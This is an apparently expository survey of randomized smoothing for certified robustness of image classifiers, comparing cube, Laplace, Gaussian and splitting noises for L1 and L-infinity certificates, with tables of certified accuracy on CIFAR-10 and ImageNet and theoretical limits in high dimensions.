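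Levine and Feizi's retrained networks show at which radii the extra levels matter. The last row of the table gives the ρ required for cube noise at the best level, which is calculated from the radius formula.

| L1 radius | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best σ for cube noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 71% | 58% | 51% | 43% | 33% | 26% | 21% | 17% |
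| Accuracy with no attack | 84% | 79% | 73% | 73% | 70% | 62% | 53% | 53% |
| ρ needed | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

At radii 0.5 and 1, the best level lies in the range tested for every noise, so the extra levels did not contribute to the leads of 9 and 20 points over Laplace noise on CIFAR-10. At radii 1.5 and 2, the best level is one step beyond that range, so the extra levels probably explain only a small part of the 27-point lead at each radius.

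The comparison is least certain from radius 3 upwards, where cube noise would certify nothing without the extra noise levels, and Laplace noise was not tested at those levels. A fair test would train Laplace networks at the same fifteen levels. The figures for cube noise may also be too low at radii 3.5 and 4, because the best level there is the widest one tried.

The required values of ρ all lie between 0.75 and 0.86, where cube noise has the largest L1 radius of the three noises at equal σ.

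### Stability training and extra data

Yang and colleagues improved their cube-noise results further with stability training, which replaces the loss of noise augmentation by

−log f(x)_y + 6 × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)).

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x, and f(x)_y is the probability of the correct class y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term trains the network to classify the clean image, and the second penalises it when noise changes the prediction.

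The CIFAR-10 experiments also used two sources of extra data. One was a set of 500,000 images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, labelled by a network trained on CIFAR-10. The other was a shrunken version of ImageNet, on which the network was pre-trained before its final layer was replaced and training continued on CIFAR-10.

| L1 radius | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, cube noise | 55% | 49% | 42% | 25% |
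| with stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, cube noise | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |
| with stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 28% |
| with stability training and extra labelled images | 74% | 63% | 48% | 31% |
| with stability training and pre-training | 74% | 62% | 48% | 33% |

On ImageNet at radius 4, stability training adds 14 points, while switching from Laplace to cube noise adds 11. On CIFAR-10, stability training helps little at small radii but a lot at large ones. Extra data raises accuracy by four points at radius 0.5 and by up to five at radius 4, but by only one at radius 2.

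Stability training also changes which σ is best. In Levine and Feizi's networks, the best σ at radius 4 falls from 3.5 to 2.5. At 2.5, certifying that radius requires a ρ of 0.96, which about 27% of the CIFAR-10 test images reach. At such a high ρ, Laplace noise has a slightly larger radius than cube noise at the same σ, so it might gain more from this training. Yang and colleagues retrained only their best models this way, and those all used cube noise, so the improved figures do not show how the noises compare under stability training.

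### Better certificates or better networks

Cube noise can raise certified accuracy by giving a larger radius at the same ρ or by letting the network reach a higher ρ. We can check only the first effect from the radius formulas.

To control for the second, Yang and colleagues compared networks with the same training accuracy under noise. At an L1 radius of 0.25, cube noise gave clearly higher certified accuracy on both datasets, except where training accuracy was very close to 1. The formulas can explain this exception. Training accuracy is highest at the lowest noise level, σ = 0.15, where this radius requires a ρ of 0.98 with cube noise and 0.95 with either of the others.

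Part of the gain comes from the certificate, but Yang and colleagues concluded that much more of it comes from how well a network learns under each noise. They based this on repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment with two simpler networks.

The simplest was a fully connected network with hidden layers of 2,048 and 512 units. Each unit in its first layer computes a weighted sum of all 3,072 pixel values, and the design doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours. At any fixed σ, the network's accuracy without an attack was the same under all three noises, on both training and test images. Cube noise still certified the most, but by a smaller margin than with the Wide ResNet.

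AlexNet, an early convolutional network, was much more accurate with cube noise than with the other noises at the same σ. With the Wide ResNet the difference was even larger, and certified accuracy rose with it. Both training and test accuracy were higher with cube noise, so it makes the noisy training images themselves easier for these networks to fit.

The fully connected network isolates the effect of the certificate only imperfectly, because two networks with equal accuracy could have different values of ρ. Accuracy counts the images for which the correct class is the most frequent answer, whereas the radius also depends on how frequent that answer is.

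### Rotating the images and rotating the noise

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the training advantage depends on how the noise lines up with the pixels. They used one fixed rotation matrix W throughout training and testing. The rotation acts on the image as a vector of 3,072 pixel values and replaces each value with a weighted sum of all of them. This scrambles the image but preserves L2 distances.

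One experiment applied a rotation W to only the images, so the Wide ResNet received Wx + δ. Cube noise still led to higher training accuracy, but its advantage shrank. The other experiment rotated only the noise, so the network received x + Wδ, and the advantage vanished. Both experiments compared only accuracy without an attack, because the certificates are not guaranteed to hold after a rotation.

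The first result suggests that convolutional filters help a network exploit cube noise when neighbouring pixels are related, as they are in natural images. Some advantage remains when the pixels are unrelated.

The central limit theorem makes the second result less surprising. Each coordinate of Wδ is a weighted sum of 3,072 independent noise values, so it is close to Gaussian whether δ is cube, Laplace or Gaussian noise. A small filter therefore receives almost the same noise in all three cases. The experiment confirms that the advantage needs uniform noise aligned with the pixel axes, but it cannot show what the network does with that noise.

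Yang and colleagues infer that the architecture, the images and the noise interact, and that a good noise must balance its certificate against its compatibility with the network. The Wulff crystal theorem covers only the certificate, since the growth rate Φ depends only on the noise. An architecture that learned better under Laplace noise could reverse the ranking in certified accuracy without contradicting the theorem. The ablations used only three networks and one dataset, so the size of the training advantage may be quite different for other architectures, such as vision transformers.

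### What happens without noise training

The certificate is valid for any base classifier, but a network trained only on clean images usually has a low ρ under noise. Lin and colleagues measured how this affects L1 certificates for CIFAR-10. The Laplace figures here use the certificate of Teng, Lee and Yuan.

| L1 radius | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, no noise in training | 12.8% | 12.3% | 11.2% | 10.2% |
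| Cube, no noise in training | 10.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Laplace, noise in training | 60.4% | 38.8% | 16.3% | 7.1% |
| Cube, noise in training | 69.8% | 59.4% | 43.7% | 29.2% |

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that always returns the same class has a certified accuracy of 10% at every radius. The networks trained without noise have about the same accuracy, and it hardly falls as the radius grows. They are probably returning one class for most noisy images. The small differences between the noises mean little. For cube noise, the accuracy even rises between radii 0.5 and 2, which is impossible for one network on one set of images.

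On ImageNet, where a constant answer would be right about 0.1% of the time, the same noises certify less than 6% at radius 0.5 and 0.7% at radius 3. Gaussian noise fails in the same way. Lin and colleagues report that at σ = 0.5, with no attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 8.4% without noise training and 63.4% with it.

In the 2020 results on CIFAR-10, Laplace noise at radius 3 and above certifies less than the 10% baseline, which a classifier could reach by giving every image the same label. At radius 4, cube noise certifies 18%, which is 15 points above Laplace noise but only 8 points above that baseline.

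### Choosing and comparing noises in practice

A designer should train the network on the same noise used to certify it, matching both shape and level. Cohen and colleagues certified with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 and varied the σ used in training. Certified accuracy was highest when the two levels matched, and training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much. Yang and colleagues' tests with mismatched noises showed that matching the shape matters too.

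The noise level σ should suit the target L1 radius. For cube noise on CIFAR-10, the best σ in Levine and Feizi's table is between 0.8 and 1.2 times that radius, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. With stability training, it is between about 0.6 and 1.0 times the radius. These ratios are a reasonable place to start searching for σ on similar images.

No noise level works well at every radius, as Sun and colleagues also found for Gaussian noise. The cube-noise network that does best at radius 4 classifies only 53% of images correctly with no attack, compared with 84% for the one that does best at radius 0.5. A user who deploys one network gets that network's accuracy at each radius, not the whole envelope. Choosing σ on images kept apart from the final test is also better, because picking the best of fifteen networks on the test set slightly overstates its accuracy.

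When comparing two noises, a designer should train both at the same values of σ and widen the range until neither performs best at an endpoint. The designer should also report accuracy with no attack alongside every certified result. In one of Levine and Feizi's tests at σ = 3.5, cube noise appeared to beat a rival at large radii, but accuracy with cube noise and no attack was only about 10%, so they dismissed the certificates as vacuous.

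It is also worth finding out how much of a gain comes from the certificate and how much from the network. Suppose that the target radius equals σ. Cube noise then needs a ρ of at least 0.79, Gaussian noise 0.84 and Laplace noise 0.88. To split the gain of cube noise over Laplace noise:

1. Train a network on Laplace noise, measure ρ under that noise for each test image, and count the correctly classified images with a ρ above 0.88. This gives the certified accuracy for Laplace noise.
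2. Using the same measurements, count the images with a ρ above 0.79. The increase is the gain from a larger radius per ρ. This count is only a diagnostic and certifies nothing, because the threshold belongs to a different noise.
3. Train a second network on cube noise, measure ρ under cube noise, and again count the images above 0.79. The change from step 2 is the gain from a higher ρ.

If most of the gain appears in step 3, the gain depends on the network and the data, so the designer should repeat the comparison after changing either.

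## L-infinity: when the Wulff crystal cannot be sampled

Against L1 changes, the Wulff crystal is a cube, which can be sampled by drawing one uniform random number per pixel value. An L-infinity attacker may change every pixel value by up to r at once. For this attacker, the Wulff crystal is a polytope that Yang and colleagues found too complex to sample from, so they used round noise instead. L-infinity matters most in practice. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum and colleagues call it the most standard way to model an attack, with typical budgets of 8 or 16 brightness levels out of 255.

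### The crystal in d dimensions

The recipe builds the crystal Z from one segment for each pair of opposite vertices of the L-infinity ball, which are the 2^d sign vectors. This gives 2^(d-1) segments, a 925-digit number for a CIFAR-10 image.

The number of corners grows even faster with the dimension d, roughly like 2 to the power d². The crystal has 4 corners in the plane, 14 in three dimensions, 104 in four, 1,882 in five and 94,572 in six. Yang and colleagues note that the properties of this polytope are tied to many open problems in combinatorics.

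The simple ways of drawing a uniform random point from a shape fail here. Drawing points from a surrounding ball and keeping those that land in the crystal is impractical because, at d = 3,072, the crystal fills less than 10^(−300) of the smallest ball around it. Multiplying each segment by a random coefficient and adding the results gives a uniform point of the diamond in the plane, but when there are more segments than dimensions, the terms partly cancel and the points crowd towards the centre.

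General methods for sampling from a convex body walk through it at random and must test at every step whether a point is still inside. For Z, this means checking x·w ≤ h(w) for every direction w, where h(w) is an average over 2^d sign vectors. Training one CIFAR-10 network for 120 passes takes six million noise samples, so a correct but slow method would be of little use.

### A ball in place of the crystal

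The crystal extends a distance h(w) in the direction of a unit vector w, where h(w) is the average of |w·v| over all sign vectors v. This distance is 1 along an axis. Halfway between two axes it is 1/√2, or about 0.71, because the two terms of w·v cancel for half of the sign vectors. Yang and colleagues point out that these are the largest and smallest values of h, so the crystal contains a ball of radius 1/√2 and fits inside a ball of radius 1.

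Most directions w are far from the extremes and spread their length over many coordinates. For such a w, w·v is a sum of many small random terms, so it is approximately standard normal and its average absolute value is about 0.80. The crystal therefore extends about 0.80 in nearly every direction, much like a ball.

By the theorem for uniform noise, the lowest possible growth rate at volume 1 is (d/2) × Vol(Z)^(1/d). Z has at least the volume of the ball inside it, so in high dimensions the ball's rate is at most about 13% above that minimum.

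For a sharper estimate, Yang and colleagues express the crystal's volume through random determinants. Let X be a d-by-d matrix whose entries are independent random signs. Then Vol(Z) is 2^d/d! times the average of |det X|, and the optimal rate becomes

Φ = d × (average of |det X| / d!)^(1/d).

In three dimensions the average of |det X| is 1.5, which gives the 1.89 of the rhombic dodecahedron. For large d, the paper uses a theorem by Nguyen and Vu (2014), which implies that the logarithm of |det X| is approximately normal with mean ½ log((d − 1)!), and computes the average as if |det X| were exactly lognormal. This step is heuristic, because rare, very large determinants could dominate the average without affecting the normal approximation. The paper treats the crystal's shadow in a similar way and checks the approximations numerically for moderately large d. The result, which it labels a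 claim rather than a theorem, is that the crystal's rate is √(e·d) in the limit, the same as the ball's.

The heuristic looks safe because the formula takes a d-th root. At d = 3,072, an error of a factor of 1,000 in the average determinant would change the rate by only 0.2%. The limit also follows without the heuristic. The average of (det X)² is exactly d!, so the average of |det X| is at most √(d!). By Nguyen and Vu's theorem, |det X| exceeds √((d − 1)!) about half the time, so its average is at least about half that value. The ratio of the two bounds' d-th roots tends to 1 as d grows, so both bounds give the same limit.

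The next table gives the rates for shapes of volume 1 under the shift (1, …, 1), the worst shift for an L-infinity budget of 1.

| Shape | Rate for large d | At d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Wulff crystal | √(e·d) ≈ 1.65√d | 91 |
| Ball | √(e·d) ≈ 1.65√d | 91 |
| Cross-polytope | 2.17√d | 120 |
| Cube | d | 3,072 |

The cube, the best shape against L1 changes, is worse than the ball here by a factor of 34. Comparing the shapes at equal σ instead of equal volume changes little. At σ = 1, the rates are about 22 for the ball, 31 for the cross-polytope and 887 for the cube. The ball has the smallest σ for its volume, so switching from equal volume to equal σ can only improve its result relative to the crystal's.

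The same holds for noise whose density varies. The density theorem compares superlevel sets layer by layer, and in each layer a ball does almost as well as a crystal of equal volume. So when ρ is just above 1/2, round noise does almost as well as crystal-shaped noise.

### The certificates at equal noise level

For Gaussian noise, the L-infinity radius follows from the L2 radius. A change of L-infinity size r has an L2 length of at most r√d, and the corner (r, …, r) attains this length. The exact radius is therefore

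R = σ z(ρ)/√d,

where z(ρ) is the normal quantile.

Cube noise of half-width λ also has an exact formula. If the attacker shifts every coordinate by r, each one stays inside its original range with probability 1 − r/(2λ), and all of them do with that probability raised to the power d. The error stays below one half as long as this exceeds 3/2 − ρ, which gives

R = 2λ(1 − (3/2 − ρ)^(1/d)).

The table compares several noises at σ = 1, ρ = 0.9 and d = 3,072. The last column converts the radius to brightness levels out of 255.

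| Noise | L-infinity radius | Brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.0231 | 5.9 |
| Uniform on a ball | 0.0189 | 4.8 |
| Laplace (approximate) | 0.0163 | 4.2 |
| exp(−‖x‖∞/λ) | 0.0009 | 0.23 |
| Cube | 0.0006 | 0.15 |

Cube noise fails because it has a sharp edge in every coordinate. A shift of 0.0006 pushes any given coordinate over its edge with a probability of about one in 6,000. With 3,072 coordinates, the chance that at least one goes over is 40%, which in the worst case lowers a ρ of 0.9 to 0.5, the limit for certification. Even a base classifier that is right on every noisy copy gets a radius of only 0.0008, so the training advantage cube noise showed against L1 changes cannot help here.

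Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with the theory. Noises with spherical level sets certified more images against L-infinity changes than noises with cubical or cross-polytope level sets.

These radii are still small. To certify a change of 8 brightness levels at ρ = 0.9, Gaussian noise needs a σ of 1.36 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 values, it needs a σ of 9.5, more than nine times the full brightness range.

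### When smoothing is useful

Since the ball is nearly the best shape, any large improvement would have to come from something other than shape. Yang and colleagues prove a second theorem that limits such improvements. The theorem has to exclude extremely wide noise, which certifies any radius but makes all images look alike.

They do this by defining useful smoothing. A smoothing scheme assigns to each input x a distribution q_x, from which the user draws the noisy copies of x. Adding the same noise to every input is the usual case, but the definition lets the noise vary with x in any way. The scheme is useful with parameters ε, s and ℓ if it meets two conditions:

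1. **Robustness.** If x and y are less than ε apart, every region with probability at least 1/2 + s under q_x has probability at least 1/2 under q_y.
2. **Accuracy.** If x and y are at least 1 apart, some region has probabilities under q_x and q_y that differ by at least ℓ.

The first condition means that an input with ρ = 1/2 + s has a certified radius of at least ε. The second means that some classifier, possibly a contrived one, can tell noisy copies of x from noisy copies of y better than chance.

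With Gaussian noise, the conditions conflict for L-infinity. Two images that differ by 1 in a single pixel value are 1 apart in L-infinity, and σ cannot be much larger than 1 if they are to remain distinguishable. But an attacker who changes every value by ε moves the image an L2 distance of ε√d, and the noise can mask a distance only of order σ. So ε can be at most of order 1/√d.

### The cotype limit

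To extend this conclusion to all schemes, Yang and colleagues treat smoothing as a map from each input x to a distribution q_x, and measure the distance between distributions by total variation. A useful scheme must give nearby inputs similar distributions and distant inputs dissimilar ones, but this is impossible in some normed spaces.

The obstacle is a quantity called the cotype-2 constant. For a given norm, it is the smallest C such that, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ,

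average of ‖±x₁ ± … ± xₙ‖ over all signs ≥ (1/C) × √(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖²).

For the L1 and L2 norms, C stays bounded as d grows, but for L-infinity it must be at least √d. This is because every signed sum of the d unit vectors along the axes is a corner of the cube and has size 1, while the square root on the right is √d. An L-infinity attacker can therefore change all d coordinates at once with a perturbation no larger than a change to one of them.

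The proof then runs as follows:

1. By the robustness condition, inputs less than ε apart have distributions within a total variation distance of 2s. The condition directly limits only regions of probability one half, but the growth function is concave, so no other region can gain more than twice as much.
2. By the accuracy condition, inputs at least 1 apart have distributions at least ℓ apart.
3. Theorems on metric embeddings by Andoni, Krauthgamer and Razenshteyn (2018) turn such a map into a linear one. Its target is a space much like L1, with a bounded cotype constant. The map's distortion, the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretching of distances, is at most of order (s/ℓ)^(1/4)/ε.
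4. A linear map into a space with a bounded cotype constant must have a distortion of at least order C.

Comparing the last two steps gives

ε ≤ K × (s/ℓ)^(1/4) / C,

where K is a universal constant. For an Lp norm with p above 2, C is at least of order d^(1/2 − 1/p). The certified radius is then at most of order d^(−1/4) for L4 and d^(−1/2) for L-infinity. For L1 and L2 it is at most a constant. Gaussian noise attains these orders for every p, so no other noise can improve on it by more than a constant factor as d grows. Yang and colleagues observe that the L1 radii at which they obtained useful accuracy were indeed of similar size on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

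The theorem requires s/ℓ to be small, and the proof uses the value 1/162. Since ℓ cannot exceed 1, the proof directly limits the guaranteed radius only for ρ up to about 0.506. For higher ρ, the evidence comes from two papers that appeared at about the same time.

### Two concurrent results

Blum and colleagues ask how wide the noise must be. They consider additive noise that guarantees an L-infinity radius of r for every input where the top class leads the runner-up by more than δ in probability. They prove that

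σ² ≥ r² × d × (1 − δ)/(800 δ²).

This covers every δ below 1, and so every ρ. At least 99% of the pixel values must each receive noise whose variance grows in proportion to d.

In the proof, Blum and colleagues consider the noise along one direction at a time. If shifting the noise by a given distance changes its distribution only slightly, no interval of that length contains much of its probability, so the noise must be spread out along that direction. They then construct at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions in which a change is long in L2 but small in L-infinity. The noise must be wide along all of them, and by the Pythagorean theorem the squared widths add up.

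The constant 800 makes the bound numerically weak. For a radius of 8 brightness levels at d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.9 with two classes, it only requires σ ≥ 0.034, about 40 times less than Gaussian noise needs. The theorem is useful because it shows how the required σ grows with d.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, cover fewer noises but obtain tighter numbers. They assume that the noise values on different pixels are independent and share one symmetric distribution. For two classes, their bound on the L-infinity radius is

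R ≤ σ/√(2d(1 − ρ)).

At ρ = 0.9 this is 2.24σ/√d, compared with 1.28σ/√d for the Gaussian. Noise of this kind can therefore certify at most about 1.74 times the Gaussian's radius at the same σ.

The worst-case classifier sums the pixel values and returns the wrong class when the sum exceeds a threshold. If an attacker raises each of the d values slightly, the sum rises by d times as much. Kumar and colleagues bound the spread of the sum with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but is loose. When d is large, the sum is nearly normal by the central limit theorem. So if the noise distribution on each pixel stays fixed as d grows, the best possible radius is at most σ z(ρ)/√d in the limit, which is the radius Gaussian noise gives.

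| Result | Noises covered | Limit for L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Any scheme, even if the noise depends on the input | Radius at most of order d^(−1/2), for ρ near 1/2 |
| Blum and colleagues | Any additive noise | σ at least of order r√d |
| Kumar and colleagues | Independent, identical, symmetric noise on each pixel | Radius at most 1.74 times the Gaussian's at ρ = 0.9 |

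*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a related L2 theorem by Wu and colleagues (2021). For any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin, the L2 radius is at most 5/√d times the length that the noise vector stays below with probability about ρ. In high dimensions, a Gaussian noise vector has length close to σ√d, so the limit for Gaussian noise is about 5σ regardless of d.

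### Does a real classifier need to see single pixels?

For L-infinity, the accuracy condition that Yang and colleagues call very mild is more demanding than it sounds, because it requires noisy copies of two images to remain distinguishable even when the originals differ in just one pixel value. Photo classifiers seldom need this. Pictures of a cat and a truck differ in a large share of their pixels, so the L2 distance between them grows roughly like √d. Noise whose σ also grows like √d might leave them distinguishable, and it would certify an L-infinity radius that does not shrink as d grows.

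Cohen and colleagues had made a similar argument about resolution. Enlarging an image turns each original pixel into a block of pixels, and averaging over the block removes much of the noise. A larger version of the same image should therefore tolerate wider noise.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images of 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.12, the larger images had larger L-infinity radii, because ρ rose by more than enough to offset the factor of √d. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. Certified accuracy at each L-infinity radius stayed about the same.

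Both experiments vary the resolution of the same pictures. Kumar and colleagues regard this as artificial, since people normally use high resolution for tasks that need the extra detail. They also compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, which has 49 times as many values per image, at σ = 0.25. The median L2 radius was not much larger on ImageNet, so the L-infinity radius shrank by nearly the factor of 7 that the formula predicts. The obstacle therefore affects current datasets, although it depends on how much fine detail the task requires as well as on d.

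Kumar and colleagues also checked whether some noise shapes lead to a higher ρ. They retrained a 110-layer network with noise whose density on each pixel was proportional to exp(−|x/b|^q). At a given σ, the exponent q had almost no effect on ρ for the image with the median radius. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that convolutional networks learn much better under cube noise. The two results may be compatible, because the networks differed and ρ for the median image is little evidence about the other images. For L-infinity, the disagreement doesn't matter for cube noise, because its radius is tiny even at ρ = 1.

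### Ways around the limit

Yang and colleagues suggest two ways around the limit. One is to collect more information about the base classifier than ρ. An algorithm by Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) computes many statistics of the classifier's outputs, but it takes about 100 times as long. The other is to make use of having more than two classes, since the theorem covers only two. Existing certificates consider the top two classes and bound the change in each one separately, so the limit still applies to them.

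Kumar and colleagues recommend noise that adapts to the input. The cotype theorem covers such noise, so adaptation alone cannot improve the order of the radius near ρ = 1/2 if the certificate uses only ρ and the accuracy condition holds. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that existing input-dependent methods also suffer in high dimensions.

Blum and colleagues propose reducing the dimension before smoothing, for example with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which images vary most. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* takes this approach by smoothing in a low-dimensional space that omits features that carry little statistical information but that an attacker could exploit.

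Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels shows why this can help. If no pixel value changes by more than r, no block average does either, but there are only a quarter as many values. Gaussian noise added to the averages then certifies twice the L-infinity radius at the same σ and ρ. Averaging loses detail, because a change of 1 in a single pixel changes the block average by only a quarter. The method therefore avoids the limit by giving up part of the accuracy condition.

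At small radii, ordinary Gaussian smoothing did well in 2020. Blum and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 images against changes of 2 brightness levels by dividing the L2 radius by √d. They trained the network with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and compared it with published results for models that used no extra data:

| Method | Certified accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|
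| Gaussian smoothing with TRADES | 62.6% | 78.8% |
| Gaussian smoothing, Salman and colleagues (2019) | 60.8% | 82.1% |
| Best method without smoothing in the comparison | 54.0% | 72.0% |

At their noise level of σ = 0.12, certifying a radius of 2 brightness levels takes a ρ of 0.99985, and the largest radius possible with 100,000 noisy copies per image is about 2.1 levels.

Networks with a built-in limit on their sensitivity can certify robustness without noise. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studies such networks for L-infinity. It considers data whose features are all 0 or 1, so any two different inputs are 1 apart. On that data, a classifier that returns the label of the nearest training example has a certified L-infinity radius of 1/2 in every dimension. This holds even if the correct label depends on a single feature,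 the case in which smoothing has to satisfy the full accuracy condition. The d^(−1/2) limit therefore comes from smoothing, not from L-infinity robustness itself. Conventional layers with bounded sensitivity certify a radius of at most 1/(2d) on some of these datasets, which is even worse than smoothing. Networks that can sort their inputs or compute L-infinity distances avoid this limit, and the paper reports that its own such network certifies more than earlier sensitivity-limited networks on several datasets.

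## How much L1 certificates can improve on independent cube noise

Several later methods report certifying more images against L1 changes than cube noise did in 2020. The argument for cube noise assumes that the user adds noise from the same distribution to every input, the certificate uses only ρ, and the attacker may make any change in the L1 ball. To improve on cube noise, a method has to drop one of these assumptions or get a higher ρ from the network.

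### What other additive noises can gain

The Wulff crystal theorem ranks noises only when ρ is just above 1/2. For L1 changes, another argument extends the conclusion to higher ρ. Suppose the noise on each pixel value has a symmetric density with a single peak at zero. Let t be the value that the noise on one pixel exceeds with probability 1 − ρ, and suppose the base classifier is wrong exactly when that pixel's noise exceeds t. Raising the pixel by t then increases the error probability to one half, so the certified L1 radius cannot exceed t.

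An inequality that Gauss published in 1823 limits t. For ρ up to 5/6, it gives

t ≤ 2√3 s(ρ − 1/2),

where s is the root mean square noise on that pixel. At least one pixel has an s no larger than σ, and with s = σ the right-hand side is exactly the radius for cube noise. So no additive noise of this kind can certify a larger L1 radius than cube noise at equal σ when ρ is at most 5/6. At ρ = 0.9, the inequality leaves room for a gain of at most 8%. Of the eight target radii for which Levine and Feizi retrained cube-noise networks, six needed a ρ below 5/6 at the best noise level.

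This limits what an automatic search over noises can achieve. The limit applies to UniCR's search too, since UniCR still adds noise and certifies from ρ alone. If the tuned density has a single peak on each pixel, it can beat cube noise at ρ below 5/6 only if the network classifies better under it.

### Splitting noise

Levine and Feizi drop the assumption that the noise is additive. Their splitting noise cuts each pixel's range at a random point and replaces the pixel value with the midpoint of the piece that contains it. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and λ again sets the noise level. When λ is at least 1/2, the procedure for pixel i is as follows:

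1. Draw a cut sᵢ uniformly between 0 and 2λ.
2. If sᵢ is below 1, it divides the range into a lower piece from 0 to sᵢ and an upper piece from sᵢ to 1. Replace the pixel value with the midpoint of its piece.
3. If sᵢ is 1 or more, it misses the range. Replace the pixel value with 1/2.

When λ = 1.5, the cut lies between 0 and 3. A pixel value of 0.2 becomes 0.3 if the cut is at 0.6, 0.55 if it is at 0.1, and 0.5 if it is at 2. When λ is below 1/2, the method splits the range into more pieces by making further cuts at intervals of 2λ.

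The certificate needs only a few lines of proof. Let x and x′ be two images, and use the same cuts for both.

1. Pixel i receives different replacements in the two images only if a cut falls between xᵢ and x′ᵢ. This has probability |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|/(2λ).
2. By the union bound, the probability that at least one event in a list occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any pixel differs is therefore at most ‖x − x′‖₁/(2λ).
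3. If no pixel differs, the base classifier receives the same input twice and gives the same answer.

The probability of any class thus changes by at most 1/(2λ) per unit of L1 distance the input moves. Cube noise of half-width λ has the same bound, so splitting noise certifies the same radius as cube noise when λ and the class probabilities are equal.

### Why the cuts may depend on one another

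The union bound holds whether or not the events are independent, so the proof requires each cut to be uniform, but the cuts on different pixels don't have to be independent. One could even use the same cut for every pixel.

With additive noise, the bound can fail when pixels share the same noise. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample with two pixels and λ = 1/2, where the bound would be 1 per unit of L1 change. Both pixels receive the same noise value, drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the base classifier answers "yes" when the first noisy value exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The difference is always 0.6 for the image (0.8, 0.2) and 0.2 for (0.6, 0.4), so the classifier always answers yes for the first image and no for the second. The images are 0.4 apart in L1, so the bound would allow the probability of a yes to change by at most 0.4, but it drops from 1 to 0.

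Adding the same number to both pixels moves an image along a diagonal line, and these two images lie on different parallel lines. Their noisy copies therefore never coincide, so a certificate has no overlap to use. Under splitting noise with one shared cut, the two images become different inputs only if the cut lands between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. This happens with probability 0.4, which matches the bound.

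### An exact certificate from a few thousand evaluations

Because the cuts may depend on one another, a single random number can determine all of them. Image files store each value in steps of 1/q, with q = 255 in the usual format, so cuts only need to be placed halfway between neighbouring levels, which leaves 2λq possible positions. With a single random number, an exact calculation takes 2λq evaluations of the base classifier, one for each position, whereas independent cuts would require going through (2λq)^d combinations for an image with d values.

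However, sharing one cut across all pixels would make wide noise useless. At λ = 1.5 the cut falls outside the pixel range two thirds of the time, and every pixel then becomes 1/2. The base classifier would receive this same grey image in two thirds of the evaluations, so its prediction for that image would win the vote for every input. To avoid this, Levine and Feizi add a fixed pseudorandom offset for each pixel to the shared number and wrap the result around at 2λ. Each cut is still uniform, but only some of the pixels become 1/2 in any one evaluation.

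The offsets must be the same in training and certification, so the user stores the random seed with the network. The choice of seed hardly matters. Across three seeds on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracies differed by at most 0.65 percentage points.

The number of evaluations per image grows with the noise level, from 441 at σ = 0.5 to 3,091 at σ = 3.5, where σ means λ/√3 as for cube noise. The usual sampling procedure takes 100,000 at every level. On one graphics card, certifying a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 3.5 took 0.41 seconds on average, compared with 13.44 seconds for cube noise. The ratio of these times, about 33, is close to the ratio of the evaluation counts.

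The resulting certificate is deterministic, so it has no chance of error from sampling. It covers attacked images whose values lie on the same grid of levels, as they must in an ordinary image file. A system that accepts finer values would have to round them first, which could at worst double the L1 size of a change to an image on the grid and so halve the guaranteed radius.

The method is specific to L1, because the union bound adds one probability per pixel, each proportional to the change in that pixel. An L-infinity change of size r can have an L1 size of rd, so even at σ = 3.5 with a unanimous vote, the certificate for a CIFAR-10 image would cover an L-infinity change of only half a brightness level. In 2021 Levine and Feizi left extending the method to other norms as an open question.

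### Where the gain comes from

Levine and Feizi used the same architectures, training settings and fifteen noise levels as Yang and colleagues. The table gives the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each L1 radius.

| L1 radius | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube noise | 71% | 58% | 43% | 26% | 17% |
| Exact splitting noise | 72% | 63% | 51% | 43% | 34% |
| Cube noise, stability training | 71% | 60% | 47% | 39% | 27% |
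| Exact splitting noise, stability training | 71% | 61% | 49% | 43% | 36% |

At radius 4, splitting noise leads cube noise by 17 points without stability training and by 9 points with it. At radius 0.5, the two are almost equal. Stability training improves the results for cube noise at every radius but worsens those for splitting noise at radii below 3. The figures for splitting noise at radii 3 and 4 may be slightly too low, because its best noise level there without stability training was σ = 3.5, the largest tried.

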